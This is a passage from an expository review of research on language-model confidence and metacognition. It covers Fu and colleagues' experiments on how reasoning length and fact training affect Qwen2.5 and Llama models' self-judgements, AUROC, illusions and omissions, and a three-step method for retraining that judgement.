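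Correlations between length and confidence could also mislead if models reasoned for longer when they were less confident. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found no consistent pattern of this in nine models. The models' confidence before and after answering did predict whether they were right. But when a model tried the same problem several times, its confidence often hardly varied between attempts and did not reliably identify the best one. Its confidence seems to have depended more on the problem than on its reasoning in each attempt.

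### A test of Koriat's idea

Koriat's theory also led Fu and colleagues to have Qwen2.5-7B judge, at successive points in its solutions, whether it could solve a mathematics problem. As the reasoning grew longer, the scores moved towards 1 for some problems and towards 0 for others.

This only weakly supports the accessibility view, which predicts that more material should raise the scores for all of them. A defender could reply that a failing solution brings less useful material to mind, but then confidence depends on the content of the reasoning as well as its amount.

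Fu and colleagues also report that AUROC rose as the model read more of its reasoning. But here AUROC measures how well the score predicts the model's own final "yes" or "no", rather than whether its solution is correct. The final judgement comes from the same two probabilities as the score, so the last score predicts it almost perfectly. AUROC would therefore rise towards 1 even if every final judgement were wrong.

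A later experiment compares correct and incorrect solutions, using the version of the model trained to judge itself. On 440 problems, AUROC was 0.60 when the model saw only the question, 0.67 when it saw half of its reasoning and 0.91 when it saw all of it. The average judgement was 0.05 higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones at the start and 0.32 higher at the end.

More material therefore helped the trained model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which fits the self-evaluation view better than the view that confidence follows volume. More than half of the improvement came in the last quarter of the reasoning, when AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.91. By then, the model could examine an almost finished solution, so its confidence was closer to confidence in an answer than to a feeling of knowing.

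### Teaching a model new facts

Training changes what a model has in memory instead of what it can read. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on the answers to trivia questions, then tested them on questions they had not seen. They measured accuracy and how well each model's yes/no judgement before answering predicted whether its answer would be right. The last two columns give the percentage-point changes in illusions (false claims to know, as a share of wrong answers) and omissions (false claims not to know, as a share of right answers).

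| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Illusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 → 22 | 0.519 → 0.503 | −27 | +13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 → 41 | 0.529 → 0.494 | +6 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 → 51 | 0.739 → 0.519 | +10 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 → 60 | 0.724 → 0.682 | −15 | +19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66 → 72 | 0.762 → 0.766 | +9 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 → 72 | 0.819 → 0.793 | +11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 → 76 | 0.672 → 0.634 | −11 | +9 |

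After training, all seven models were more accurate, but six were worse at judging which questions they could answer. Some of the changes were small, and the two smallest models could hardly judge this even before training. The 3B model's large drop accounts for much of the overall effect.

The training did not generally make models more confident. Three models had fewer illusions and more omissions afterwards, so they had become more cautious. The accessibility view would predict more confidence in models with more material to draw on. These results suggest instead that a model's knowledge can change without a matching change in how it judges that knowledge.

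In a separate experiment, training did raise confidence while lowering accuracy on new questions. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions for five rounds. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0 to 87.4 per cent, but on new questions it fell from 67.2 to 54.6 per cent. The model still predicted that it could answer almost every question, and its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519. Three further runs with slightly different settings gave AUROCs of 0.619 to 0.635, so the 0.519 figure probably overstates the decline.

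Every training example gave an answer, so the model may be overconfident because it learned that questions have answers it should give, rather than because it has more in memory.

### Training the judgement separately

Fu and colleagues repaired the model's self-judgement in three steps:

1. They taught it facts by correcting only the wrong part of its own answers, so that training disturbed the rest of the model less.
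2. They trained a separate set of adjustments to predict whether the model could answer each question. Because they used versions of the model saved at different stages of learning, the right judgement for a question could change from "no" to "yes".
3. They rewarded the model for reasoning briefly, judging whether it could answer, and then either answering correctly or explaining why it could not.

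| Stage | Accuracy on new questions (%) | AUROC | Illusions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2 | 0.688 | 68.3 |
| After step 1 | 67.9 | 0.603 | 60.1 |
| After step 2 | 69.9 | 0.770 | 47.8 |
| After step 3 | 69.2 | 0.809 | 43.2 |

Even the gentler way of teaching facts made self-judgement worse, and most of the recovery came from training the judgement itself. The final model still predicted that it could answer 43 per cent of the questions it got wrong. EliCal, an existing method, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model without teaching it any facts, though it lowered accuracy to 62.2 per cent. The repair's main benefit is therefore that self-judgement remains good after the model learns new facts.

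The judgement also needs retraining whenever the model learns more facts. Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts in succession, and its accuracy on new questions hardly changed, from 65.9 per cent after the first batch to 66.1 after the third. When they left the judgement as it was after the first batch, illusions rose from 45.5 to 75.2 per cent and AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754. When they retrained it after each batch, illusions fell to 19.5 per cent and AUROC barely changed, at 0.797. Learning more facts made the unchanged judgement more confident without making the model more accurate on new questions, as the accessibility view would predict.

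Even after training that rewarded correct judgements, the model's confidence did not depend on correctness alone. It was also higher when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Fu and colleagues selected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, then compared its judgements with how often it had given its most common wrong answer. The average judgement was 0.413 when that answer made up at most a fifth of the attempts, and 0.808 when it made up more than four fifths. This last group had only 31 questions, and the overall correlation was modest (0.24). But since every answer was wrong, knowledge of the right answer cannot explain the difference.
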